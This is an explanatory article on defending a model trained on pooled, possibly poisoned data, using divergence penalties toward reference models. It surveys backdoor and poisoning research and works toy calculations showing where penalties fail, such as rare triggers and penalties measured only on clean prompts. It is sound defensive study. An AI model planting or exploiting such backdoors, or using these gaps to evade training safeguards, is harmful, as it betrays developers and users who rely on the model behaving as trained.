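# Training one model on pooled data from possibly poisoned sources, with a penalty for moving away from reference models

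## The problem: several data sources, one model, and an unknown poisoned share

Machine-learning models often learn from data supplied by many parties. A company that wants a language model to answer customer questions may buy example conversations from contractors, gather others from its users and download the rest from public repositories. Some of these suppliers may be malicious and can write examples that teach the model something the company does not want. One safeguard is to train a single model on the pooled data, with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from one or more fixed reference models. How much protection this gives depends on what the adversary controls and where the reference models come from.

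Suppose a developer is fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower task after it has learned from a large body of text. Ten contributors each deliver 1,000 examples, and each example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. Two of the contributors are malicious, but the developer does not know how many are or which ones. Each contributor's dataset is called a source, so there are N = 10 sources with m = 1,000 examples each, and the share of sources that are poisoned is α = 0.2. Pooling means merging all 10,000 examples into one training set and fitting one model to it.

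Fitting means choosing the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that its average error on the training set is as small as possible. Write θ for the parameters and ℓ for the loss, which is the error on one example (for a language model, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the supplied answer). Training then minimises

L(θ) = (1/Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(θ; xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ),

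where xᵢⱼ and yᵢⱼ are the j-th prompt and answer from source i. Every example has the same weight, 1/10,000, and nothing in the formula depends on who supplied it. That makes the fit easy to push around. If the "model" is a single number and the loss is the squared distance to each data point, the best fit is the mean. With 8,000 honest points at 0 and 2,000 poisoned points at 10, the fitted number is 2. If the attackers write 1,000 instead of 10, it is 200. A language model is far more complicated than a mean, but the imbalance remains: attackers pick their examples for effect, and honest contributors do not.

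### What poisoned data can do

Poisoning manipulates a model's training to change how it behaves afterwards. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), sorts attacks by aim. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the model's error across ordinary inputs. Targeted poisoning makes it fail on particular inputs the attacker has picked. Backdoor poisoning plants behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a certain name. Backdoors are hard to notice because a developer who does not know the trigger will rarely test for it. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, which is how often the planted behaviour appears when the trigger is present, and the model's performance on clean inputs.

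*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker only supplies data and the victim trains the model, from model poisoning, where the attacker also interferes with the training procedure and supplies the finished model. The two malicious contributors can only poison data, but whoever published the developer's starting model could have poisoned that model.

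A small experiment shows that a backdoored model can still score well on ordinary tests. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to sort security alerts into malicious and benign. To 1,000 correctly labelled alerts they added 100 malicious ones from a user named Alice, all labelled benign. Both models then classified every malicious test alert from Alice as benign. Both also scored 82.7% on the ordinary test set, up from about 18% before fine-tuning, so anyone comparing only these scores would have thought the poisoned models were an improvement. The poisoning explains less of the result for Qwen, because a Qwen model fine-tuned only on clean alerts already misjudged 71% of Alice's alerts, compared with 20% for Llama. Still, only one training example in eleven was poisoned, less than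 half the share that two malicious contributors out of ten could supply.

### Corrupted examples and corrupted sources

The oldest way to model such an adversary is to let it alter a fixed share of the examples, wherever they are. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) cite the classic result that if the adversary can rewrite a share α of the examples in yes-or-no classification, no learning method can reliably bring the error below 2α, however much data there is. With a fifth of the examples corrupted, that limit is 40%.

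Konstantinov and colleagues instead study an adversary who corrupts whole sources. In the ten-contributor case, 2,000 of the 10,000 examples are still bad, but they all come from two sources, and the other eight are intact. A learner that has a record of which source each example came from can compare the sources with one another. Konstantinov and colleagues show that such a learner can approach the best attainable error as each source's data grows, provided that fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. They also prove that learning from pooled data can fail because pooling discards the record of where each example came from.

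They define two versions of the whole-source adversary. A fixed-set adversary controls a set of sources that does not depend on the data. For example, hackers might have broken into contributors 3 and 7 and be limited to those two, whatever they contain. A flexible-set adversary looks at all ten honest datasets before choosing which two to replace. Some of the 45 possible pairs are much more useful to it than others. If only contributors 4 and 9 collected examples of refund disputes, it can choose those two and remove all the honest evidence on the subject, even without adding false examples. A fixed-set adversary could do this only by luck. The two are otherwise equally strong, since both may know all the data, the distribution behind it and the learner's algorithm.

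A corrupted source can still contain clean data. In *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, the attacker is a data contributor who alters only some of the images it supplies. The whole-source definitions also allow this, but they assume that all honest contributors' data comes from one common distribution. Real contributors differ in their customers, their languages and how careful they are, so an honest source can look unusual.

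In most poisoning experiments on language models, researchers scatter poisoned documents at random through a clean collection instead of dividing the data into sources. This loses little realism for pooled training, because pooling erases information about the sources anyway. However, these experiments cannot show what a learner would gain by keeping that information.

### Where a reference model comes from, and whom it trusts

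With a penalty, training minimises L(θ) + λ·D(θ), where D(θ) measures how far the model has moved from the reference and λ is the penalty strength, the weight given to that distance. The same weight is written β in work on learning from human preferences and on reinforcement learning (training by reward). A larger λ keeps the fitted model closer to the reference, which helps only if the reference is a good one.

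The easiest reference to obtain is the model as it stood before fine-tuning. Using it assumes that its developers and its training text can be trusted. Cinà and colleagues point out that developers who fine-tune typically download the starting model from an untrusted source. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then put each model through a clean pipeline that turned it into an agent for running computer commands. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor's trigger still worked after this pipeline. On 92.7% of test prompts, at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the backdoor. If such a model were the reference, the penalty would discourage the fine-tuned model from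 unlearning the backdoor.

Some poison is less persistent. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) biased models towards one company over a rival and then fine-tuned them on clean data. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, with success rising from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. The first group measured a general leaning and the second a response to a trigger, which may explain the difference, but a starting model's size is not a reason to assume it is clean.

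A developer can instead check a small set of examples by hand and train the reference model on those alone. Many defences assume such a trusted set, including *SCR*, which describes the assumption as common in work on backdoors. The developer then doesn't have to trust any contributor, but does have to rely on the checking, which can miss poisoned examples that look harmless. A reference trained on a few hundred examples is also noisy, and keeping the final model close to it loses some of what the model could have learned from the other data.

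The remaining option is to train one reference model on each source. Ten contributors give ten references, and no particular one has to be sound. The developer must assume that honest sources are numerous and similar enough for their agreement to be informative. In the running example, two of the ten references are poisoned, and nothing marks them as such.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

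For language models the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)],

summed over the outcomes y. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. The value is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible outcomes, refusing and complying. The reference model refuses 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time. After training, the model does each half the time. With the trained model first, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), which is about −0.34 + 1.96 = 1.61 nats. With the reference first, it is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats. The order matters because the divergence is an average over the distribution that comes first. With the trained model first,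 the divergence is large when that model often produces outputs that the reference almost never produces, and infinite when it produces outputs to which the reference gives zero probability.

A model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so a training penalty averages the divergence over some collection of prompts. This average can be small even if the model has a backdoor, provided the trigger is rare. For example, if the model diverges from its reference by 1.61 nats on one prompt in a thousand and not at all on the rest, the average is only 0.0016 nats.

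### Why more clean data may not dilute the poison

Recruiting ten more honest sources to dilute the two bad ones would cut α from 0.2 to 0.1, but all 2,000 poisoned examples would remain in the pool. For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share.

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a passage of genuine text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce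 gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

They scored the attack by measuring perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger. Output was already visibly broken when the trigger raised perplexity by 50. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

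In fine-tuning, which is closer to the ten-contributor case, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack succeeded. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a separate experiment, however, further training on clean text alone slowly weakened a backdoor.

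Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested gibberish output, which is easy to teach, and left open whether the pattern holds for larger models and more complex behaviour. Later work suggests that it is common for a backdoor to need a certain number of poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, but that this number depends on the behaviour. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts it at around 50 for a compliance backdoor, across fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but none of their 161 fine-tuning runs on tool-using agents succeeded with fewer than 750. The command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues was harder still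 to teach. With a rare string as its trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents produced the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, against 20% in a matching run with 200 times as much poison. Both runs used the same amount of text, so the number and share of poisoned documents changed together and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Two contributors with 1,000 poisoned examples each would exceed the fine-tuning thresholds but might well have too few to teach a harder behaviour.

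Some theory helps explain why dilution gives so little protection. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a model with a single artificial neuron to find how much stronger the trigger must become as the poisoned share shrinks. If the model can only reweight fixed features of its input, a hundredfold cut in the share means the trigger must be ten times as strong. If the model can learn new features, as modern networks do, the trigger must be only about three times as strong. The required strength rises slowly, but because it does rise, the result does not reproduce a strictly constant count of poisoned examples.

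Dilution works better against indiscriminate damage than against backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with varying shares of corrupted text and found that the loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. A developer who worries only about general quality can therefore use the percentage of poisoned text to estimate the damage, but should count poisoned examples if backdoors are a concern.

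Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. Similarly, adding correctly labelled digits to a small image classifier's training data raised the success rate of a trigger patch from 9.8% to 60.5%.

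Their explanation uses ridge regression, which fits a line while penalising large coefficients, and so penalises moving away from a reference point of zero. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together. Any division of the credit for the planted trait between them fits the data equally well, but in their model the penalty shifts more of it to the task. The trait then stays tied to number lists and does not appear when someone called Michael asks for a story. Clean examples have the task without the trait, so the task no longer explains the trait and the credit moves to the trigger.

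Honest contributors working on the same task supply this kind of contrast. The fine-tuning sets of Souly and colleagues also included it, pairing every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused. The result is a problem for vetting sources one at a time, because a reference model trained only on a poisoned source may show no sign of the backdoor, even though the same examples plant it once the developer pools them with everyone else's.

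## What the penalty does to the fitted model

With a single reference model, training on the pooled data minimises

L(θ) + λ·D(θ),

the average loss plus the weighted distance from the reference. Training settles where any further move would raise one term by as much as it lowers the other. The penalty resists the changes that honest examples would produce as well as those that poisoned ones would. How strongly it resists each depends on how D measures distance.

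The following toy calculations illustrate the differences using invented numbers, not published results. They assume that training finds the exact minimum.

### Squared distance between parameters

The simplest choice is D(θ) = ‖θ − θ₀‖², the squared distance between the model's parameters and those of the reference, θ₀. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended this penalty for fine-tuning image classifiers. Weight decay, the standard method at the time, pulls parameters towards zero, which makes little sense when they start from useful values. Pulling them towards the starting model gave better accuracy on the new task. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine wanted to preserve what the model had already learned, and did not study poisoning.

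Suppose three equal sources supply numbers with means 0, 0 and M, where the third source is poisoned. The model is a single number θ, the loss is squared distance and the reference is 0. Leaving out a constant for the spread within each source, training minimises

(1/3)[θ² + θ² + (θ − M)²] + λθ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 + λ)θ = 2M/3, so

θ = M / (3(1 + λ)).

If M is 30, the fitted number is 10 without a penalty, 5 at λ = 1 and 1 at λ = 9. But the attacker chooses M, and raising it from 30 to 3,000 moves the fit at λ = 9 to 100. The penalty divides the poison's effect by 1 + λ but doesn't limit it. It also divides the effect of honest data by 1 + λ, so if all three sources were honest with a mean of 6, the fit at λ = 1 would be 3.

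Li and colleagues also tried penalising the absolute distance, which tends to leave some parameters exactly at their reference values. Replacing λθ² with λ|θ| in the example changes the answer to M/3 − λ/2, or to 0 if that is negative. At λ = 2, a poisoned mean of 3 has no effect, while a poisoned mean of 30 moves the fit to 9, compared with 10 without the penalty. Changing the loss helps more here than changing the penalty. If the honest numbers are all 0, minimising absolute instead of squared errors gives the median, which is 0 however large M is, even with no penalty.

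Another variant weights the penalty on each parameter by its Fisher information, which measures how strongly the reference model's outputs on its original training data respond to that parameter. This helps preserve old skills, because changes to the parameters that most affect those outputs are penalised most. But it leaves a gap as a defence, because a parameter that matters only when an unfamiliar trigger appears gets little weight, so poisoned data can change it with little penalty.

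In classification an attacker cannot write an arbitrarily large M, because the labels have a limited range. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, works out what happens instead in kernel ridge regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs and is a standard mathematical model of very wide neural networks. The penalty pulls its predictions towards zero. Suppose k poisoned examples, all labelled y, look almost identical to the triggered input, and clean examples have no influence there. With n = Nm examples in total, and similarity scaled so that identical inputs score 1, the poison shifts the prediction on the trigger by

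y · k / (nλ + k).

The shift grows in proportion to k at first and then levels off at y. With 2,000 poisoned examples in a pool of 10,000, the shift is 95% of y at λ = 0.01, 67% at λ = 0.1 and 17% at λ = 1.

This formula suggests one reason why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models. If λ stays fixed as honest data arrive, the result depends only on the share k/n, so adding honest data dilutes the poison. If the developer relaxes the penalty as the pool grows, so that nλ stays constant, only the count k matters. This is only a possible explanation, because language models are very different from kernel regression.

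A smaller shift does not always mean a weaker backdoor, because a classifier's decision depends only on which side of a threshold its output falls. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, solve ridge regression on random inputs with labels of +1 and −1. The attacker adds a fixed pattern to some inputs labelled −1 and relabels them +1. A stronger penalty reduces both the weight the model gives this pattern and the random variation in its output between inputs, and the attack's success rate depends on the ratio of the two. With about 1% of the data poisoned, and roughly as many examples per input feature as in a common set of handwritten digits, a stronger penalty tended to make the attack succeed more often. Their theory unrealistically assumes that the honest labels are unrelated to the inputs, but they report the same tendency in experiments on CIFAR-10, a set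 of small photographs.

### KL divergence in each direction

Distance between parameters is a crude guide to behaviour, because a small change to some parameters can alter a model's answers completely, while a large change to others may alter nothing. KL divergence compares the models' output probabilities directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) writes the general fine-tuning objective as a term for fitting the data plus β times the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) added a penalty of this kind to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using the model before fine-tuning as the reference and computing the divergence on the fine-tuning examples.

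KL(model‖reference) penalises a model for producing outputs that the reference rarely produces. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reverse, KL(reference‖model), penalises a model that stops producing the reference's likely outputs. A backdoor replaces the normal answer with a bad one, so either penalty discourages it.

To see how much, take an input that appears only in the poisoned data, always with the same bad answer. The reference gives this answer with probability δ = 0.000001, one in a million, and otherwise gives a normal answer. Let p be the probability of the bad answer after training. Assume that the model can change p without affecting other inputs, and that this input has the same weight in the penalty as in the loss. With the reference first, training minimises

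−ln p + λ[δ ln(δ/p) + (1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + λδ)/p = λ(1 − δ)/(1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (1 + λδ)/(1 + λ) ≈ 1/(1 + λ).

The penalty has the same effect as adding λ answers written by the reference model for every poisoned answer in the training set. The fitted probability of the poisoned answer is 0.91 at λ = 0.1 and 0.5 at λ = 1. These values barely depend on whether the reference model would give the poisoned answer once in a thousand times or once in a billion, because nearly all its answers are normal.

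With the trained model first, the objective is

−ln p + λ[p ln(p/δ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − δ))].

Its derivative is zero when 1/p = λ[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(δ/(1 − δ))]. Since ln(δ/(1 − δ)) is about −13.8, this becomes

λp[ln(p/(1 − p)) + 13.8] = 1.

The equation has no tidy solution, but trying values of p gives about 0.69 at λ = 0.1 and 0.09 at λ = 1.

| Penalty strength λ | Bad answer with KL(reference‖model) | Bad answer with KL(model‖reference) |
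|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

KL(model‖reference) gives more protection than KL(reference‖model) at ordinary penalty strengths and less at very low ones, with the crossover near λ = 0.064. If the model switches completely to the bad answer, KL(model‖reference) is finite, at ln(1/δ), or 13.8 nats, so the improved fit outweighs the penalty when λ is small enough. KL(reference‖model) grows without limit as the model's probability of the normal answer approaches zero, so the fitted model always keeps some probability on that answer.

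The fitted probability of the bad answer, p, also depends on δ, its probability under the reference, though only weakly. With the model first and λ = 1, reducing δ from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers p only from 0.09 to 0.04. At the larger δ, the bad answer is about 87,000 times as likely under the fitted model as under the reference. In both directions p is far above one in a million, because the loss on the poisoned examples, −ln p, grows without limit as p approaches zero.

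### Distance between internal activations

A penalty can also compare the vectors that pass from layer to layer inside the two models. Kaczér and colleagues used one such method, LDIFS, which came from earlier work on preventing models from forgetting concepts during fine-tuning. For each training example, they penalised the squared distance between the trained model's vectors and the original model's, at every fifth layer and every token.

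Squared distance weights every direction of change equally, but some directions affect the model's later layers more than others. Suppose each unit of movement in one direction adds 20 to the log-odds of the bad answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). A shift of 0.7 units then adds 14, which raises the bad answer's probability from one in a million to slightly more than half, while the squared distance is only 0.49. Harmless changes in other directions can incur a much larger penalty. This may help explain why LDIFS had almost no effect on the harmful behaviour that Kaczér and colleagues were trying to prevent, though they did not test that explanation.

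### Training on rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The scores usually come from a reward model, which developers train on people's judgements of which answer is better. An attacker who poisons those judgements can make the reward model score bad answers highly.

For a single prompt, write π₀(y) for the reference's probability of output y, π(y) for the trained model's, and r(y) for the reward. Training maximises

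E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π is the average over the trained model's outputs. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[Z π*(y)/π₀(y)]. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. So the best model is π*, which is the reference with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) extends this standard solution to several references.

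The solution limits what a poisoned reward can do. Take any set S of outputs, such as all the ways of complying with a harmful request. The multiplier on each is at most exp(r_max/β), and Z is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. Therefore

π*(S) ≤ π₀(S) · exp((r_max − r_min)/β).

With rewards between 0 and 1, the probability of S can rise by a factor of at most 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A bad answer that the reference gives one time in a million could therefore reach at most 2.2% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, so the bound on that answer's probability exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. If the bad answer earns 1 and all others earn 0, the model trained at β = 0.05 gives it 99.8% of the time. Its probability rises abruptly as β falls, reaching 50% at β = 1/13.8, or about 0.072.

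Unlike the results for supervised training, this bound doesn't depend on why the bad answer's reward is high, so it holds however many judgements the attacker poisoned. It requires a limited reward range, which a developer can enforce by clipping, and it applies to the exact optimum for a prompt that the penalty covers. The bound is useful only if the reference rarely gives the bad answer. If the reference already gives it 1% of the time, a limit of 22,000 times that rate doesn't restrict the fitted model at all.

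At a penalty strength of 1, with the model first in both cases, supervised training on poisoned answers raised the bad answer's probability by a factor of about 87,000, while the poisoned reward can raise it by a factor of at most 2.7. The reward is bounded, so the model gains only a limited amount by switching to the bad answer, whereas logarithmic loss keeps growing as the bad answer's probability approaches zero.

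The exponential bound also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. When the reference comes first, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the solution as βπ₀(y)/(C − r(y)), where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example where the bad answer has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the bad answer's probability at β = 0.1 is about 0.90, compared with 0.02 when the model comes first. With the reference first, this probability is roughly 1 − β for any β well below 1, and it hardly depends on how rare the answer is under the reference.

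Some developers leave out the explicit penalty. They sample answers from the current model, keep those that pass a check, and fine-tune on them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this procedure, done exactly, is equivalent to improving the model as much as possible within a limit on another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ Q(y) [P(y)/Q(y) − 1]².

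By Bayes' rule, each answer's new probability in this case is its old probability multiplied by its own pass rate and divided by the overall pass rate. If half of all answers to a prompt pass, no answer can become more than twice as likely in one round, even if a poisoned checker always approves it. The effect compounds over repeated rounds. A poisoned checker could raise an answer's probability further by rejecting nearly all the others, but the developer would then see the pass rate fall sharply.

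Chi-squared divergence is much stricter than KL divergence about rare outputs. In the one-in-a-million example, a limit of 1 nat on KL(model‖reference) allows the bad answer to reach 9.5%, while a limit of 1 on the chi-squared divergence allows 0.1%. If the answer is one in a trillion, the KL limit still allows about 4%, but the chi-squared limit allows only one in a million. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that KL divergence alone is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward model, and proposes a penalty for training on preferences that combines the two divergences. The errors it studies come from limited data, and an attacker could create worse ones, so the paper's guarantees do not carry over directly. Chi-squared divergence is also stricter about good answers that the reference rarely gives.

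### Rare triggers and average divergence

Each calculation so far is for a single prompt. Huang and colleagues instead average the divergence over prompts, and the methods Russo compares limit an average weighted by how often each situation occurs.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and training makes the model always answer those prompts with a bad response that the reference model gives one time in a million. KL(model ‖ reference) is then ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, on each triggered prompt and zero on the others, which averages to 0.0014 nats per prompt. A limit of 0.01 nats on the average would allow seven such backdoors, each with its own trigger.

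This is also a problem for some proofs. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* assumes that a model whose average divergence is below some limit makes no output, on any prompt, more than a constant number of times as likely as the reference does. The assumption is convenient for analysing honest preference data, but in the trigger example the average divergence is 0.0014 nats and the constant would have to be at least a million.

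Averaging works differently when the divergence is a penalty instead of a limit, because the benefit of fitting the poisoned data is also an average. What matters is how often triggered prompts appear in each. If they make up a share ε of the training examples and a share q of the prompts on which the developer measures the penalty, the λ in the supervised calculations becomes

λq/ε.

When the developer measures the penalty on the training data, as Kaczér and colleagues did, triggered prompts make up the same share of the prompts used for the penalty (q) as of the training data (ε), so the penalty applies at full strength even to a rare trigger. If triggered prompts make up 10% of the training data but only 0.1% of the prompts used for the penalty, a nominal strength of 1 falls to an effective strength of 0.01 on those prompts. The fitted model then gives the bad answer with probability at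 least 0.99, for either order of the divergence.

If the developer measures the penalty only on clean prompts, q is zero. Training can then completely switch the answer on triggered prompts without increasing the penalty, whatever the value of λ. This mistake is easy to make because a trusted set of clean prompts seems the natural place to check that a model still behaves normally. The penalty may still give some indirect protection, because the same parameters produce the answers to clean and triggered prompts, but this isn't guaranteed. A penalty on parameter distance avoids this gap because it doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. Its weakness is that a backdoor may need only a small change in parameters.

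A change confined to triggered prompts shows up more clearly in the average chi-squared divergence than in the average KL divergence. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the fitted model switches completely to an answer that the reference model gives with probability one in a million, the chi-squared divergence is about a million on triggered prompts and 100 on average. A limit of 1 on the average would still allow the bad answer on about 10% of triggered prompts. If the developer measures divergence only on clean prompts, neither measure detects the trigger.

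The protection also depends on the reference assigning the bad answer a low probability on triggered inputs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that if an outcome is impossible under the reference, it is also impossible under any model with a finite KL(model‖reference). Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, doesn't guarantee this. However, language models give at least a tiny probability to almost every output. The paper also studies references that learn to imitate trusted people, and finds that the amount of divergence one can safely allow grows extremely slowly with further training. In a situation without precedent, the imitator's predictions of what the people would do are uncertain, which allows simple reward-seeking behaviour. A trigger string that the reference has never seen may create such a situation, so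 one in a million could be an optimistic figure for the probability of the bad answer.

### Choosing the penalty strength

A developer normally chooses λ by training with several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. In cross-validation, the developer holds out a different part of the training set each time, so when the pool contains poison, each held-out part does too.

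In the three-source example, if the held-out data have the same means of 0, 0 and M, the number that predicts them best is M/3, which is the fit with no penalty. Cross-validation would therefore choose λ = 0, which does nothing to reduce the effect of the poison. Now suppose the held-out data are trusted, the honest sources have a mean of 1, and the reference is still 0. The penalised fit is (2 + M)/(3(1 + λ)), which equals the correct value of 1 when λ = (M − 1)/3. The best λ is 0 if the third source is honest too, 3 if its mean is 10, and 33 if its mean is 100, so no single value suits all three cases.

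In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) found much the same pattern in experiments. They trained logistic regression and small neural networks to tell two kinds of image apart, such as handwritten 0s and 8s. An attacker who knew everything about the training procedure poisoned up to 35% of the 5,000 training examples to raise the overall error. The penalties pulled the parameters towards zero. In logistic regression, a penalty strength λ chosen by cross-validation on clean data gave little protection against the attack. A very large λ limited the damage but made the model worse when there was no attack. When they chose λ using a separate set of 500 or 1,000 trusted examples, the model did well without an attack and its error rose only moderately under one. The chosen λ increased with the poisoned share and then levelled off.

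More trusted data did not always help, partly because the attacker in these experiments could see that data and design the poison around it. A trusted set too small to train a good model can still be useful for this purpose, since it is only used to choose one number.

Tuning λ on held-out error works only for damage that appears in that error. Karlsen and Eilertsen's alert classifiers scored well on an ordinary test set while missing every malicious alert from one user. Tuning λ on such a test set would select the penalty strength that suits the ordinary task, which might well be weak. Kaczér and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 for their KL penalty after trying several values and measuring the misbehaviour they wanted to prevent. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tune λ this way, because they can't measure the misbehaviour it causes.

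Another option is to estimate how much of the pool is poisoned and set the defence accordingly. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) notes that most regression defences assume the developer knows this share. It calls the assumption unrealistic and warns that a wrong estimate can harm the model whether or not there is an attack. The paper's attacks spread the damage over more poisoned points, each closer to the clean data. They got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model performed worse than an undefended one.

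## What can be proved when whole sources are corrupted

A penalty limits how far the pooled data can move a model, but it doesn't separate honest data from poisoned data. The pool may not contain enough information to tell them apart, so Konstantinov and colleagues have the learner keep a record of each example's source. Their theorems are about training in general and don't involve reference models, but they have consequences for penalised training too.

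### Why merging the sources fails

The impossibility result covers any learner that merges the sources into one dataset and then applies some procedure to it, even a procedure designed to resist outliers. For every such learner there is a classification task that one of the available models solves perfectly, and an attack on a share α of the sources, for which the learner's error exceeds

α / (8(1 − α))

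with probability above 1/20. At α = 0.2 this is 0.2/6.4, or about 3.1%. The limit stays the same however many sources there are and however large they grow.

The proof uses a task with two possible inputs, one common and one rare. Two candidate models agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one, and one of the two is correct. The rare input has probability α/(2(1 − α)), which is 12.5% at α = 0.2. In the ten-contributor case, the eight honest sources therefore contain about 1,000 correctly labelled copies of the rare input among their 8,000 examples. The attacker puts the same number of copies into the two poisoned sources with the wrong label and fills the rest with correctly labelled common inputs. The pool would look the same if the opposite label were correct, so no procedure can tell from the pool which label is right. A learner that guesses wrong has an error of 12.5%.

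That is worse than 3.1% because the formula must also hold for tiny datasets, where the rare input might by chance appear more often than the attacker can match. With 10,000 examples this practically never happens. The attack would even work on an input with a probability of 24%, since the honest sources would contain about 1,920 copies and the attacker controls 2,000 examples.

The learner can break the tie if it knows which source each example came from. Suppose the attacker divides the wrong labels evenly between the two poisoned sources. Each honest source then has about 125 correctly labeled copies of the rare input, and each poisoned source has about 500 mislabeled copies. Counting examples still gives a tie, but giving each source one vote favors the right label by eight to two.

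This is a worst-case result, for a task chosen to defeat the learner. It doesn't predict how badly pooling will do on ordinary data.

### Filtering the sources before merging them

To use the record of sources, Konstantinov and colleagues measure how much each pair of sources disagrees. Write Rᵢ(h) for the average error of model h on source i. The discrepancy between sources i and j is

d(i, j) = max over h of |Rᵢ(h) − Rⱼ(h)|,

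where h ranges over all the models the learner could choose. Two sources are close if no model does much better on one than on the other. In the two-input example, the correct model makes no errors on an honest source but gets half of a poisoned source's examples wrong, so their discrepancy is at least 0.5. Two honest sources typically differ by only one or two percentage points.

The algorithm computes the discrepancy between every pair of sources, which means 45 comparisons for ten sources. It keeps each source whose discrepancy from at least half of the others is within a threshold. Then it merges the sources it kept and trains on them as usual.

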